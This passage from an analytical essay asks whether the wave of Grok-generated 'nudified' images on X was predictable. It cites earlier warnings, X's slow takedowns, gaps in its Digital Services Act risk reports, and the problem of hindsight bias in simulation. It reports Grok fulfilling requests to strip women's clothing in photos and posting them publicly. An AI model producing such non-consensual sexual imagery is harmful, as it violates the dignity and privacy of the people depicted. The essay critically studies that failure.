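The strongest warning was an earlier episode on the same platform. Digital Camera World's *The internet is calling out Grok for nudifying photos* says that an investigative report in May 2025 found Grok fulfilling requests to remove women's clothing in photos and posting the results publicly. Grok then began to refuse similar requests. The company had therefore seen both the misuse and a way to reduce it seven months before the wave.

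There were other warnings. The Guardian's *Grok doesn’t reject prompts depicting violent and explicit content* reported that an earlier Grok image generator lacked most of the industry's usual safeguards and produced many offensive pictures of public figures. Fontana and colleagues cite a 2024 audit in which researchers reported non-consensual sexual images to X. X removed none of them within three weeks, although it quickly removed images reported for breach of copyright. Anyone assessing the new feature could have concluded that victims would struggle to get pictures taken down.

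The new feature also drew immediate criticism. PetaPixel's *Sickening Photo Trend on X Sees Women’s Clothing Being Removed by Grok* (2026) quotes an article its writer had published days earlier, which warned how convenient the tool made it to manipulate other people's pictures. That article was about photographers and artists, so it identified the dangerous design but not the harm that followed.

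Vergnolle found that none of X's three published annual risk assessments under the Digital Services Act covered Grok, and that one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) says the investigation covers X's duty to send the Commission a risk report before deploying Grok features that critically affect the platform's risks.

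A competent reviewer could therefore have predicted the kind of harm from the record alone, and could probably have predicted that public replies would be worse than private ones. A simulation might have helped by comparing several versions of the feature, but the company probably would not have acted on the result. Vergnolle cites reports that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, and argues that xAI removed its safeguards or never built them "in the name of speed, edginess, and market value". X says it has zero tolerance for non-consensual nudity.

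### How predictable the wave was

One objection is that the wave looks predictable only because of hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an event as more predictable once its outcome is known. It is easy to remember the warnings that came true and forget the many features that critics also called dangerous but that caused little trouble.

The objection is weaker against the claim that such misuse was possible, since the May 2025 episode shows it had already happened, than against claims about scale. Grok also posted its results publicly in May, yet there is no sign of anything like 3 million images. A forecaster relying on that precedent in November 2025 might reasonably have expected a few hundred cases, some bad press and a quick fix. Nothing in the earlier record indicated that the number of images would increase fourteenfold in nine days.

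Hindsight would also distort a simulation built today. Its designers would know to include the photographs, the public replies and the owner's joke, and would be tempted to adjust *R* until the totals matched. Language models trained since January 2026 have probably learned about the wave from news reports, so simulated users might reproduce it from memory. A fairer test would use only models and data from before 29 December 2025. It would also run the same simulation on other image features released around that time, including ones that caused no wave, to see how often it wrongly predicted one.
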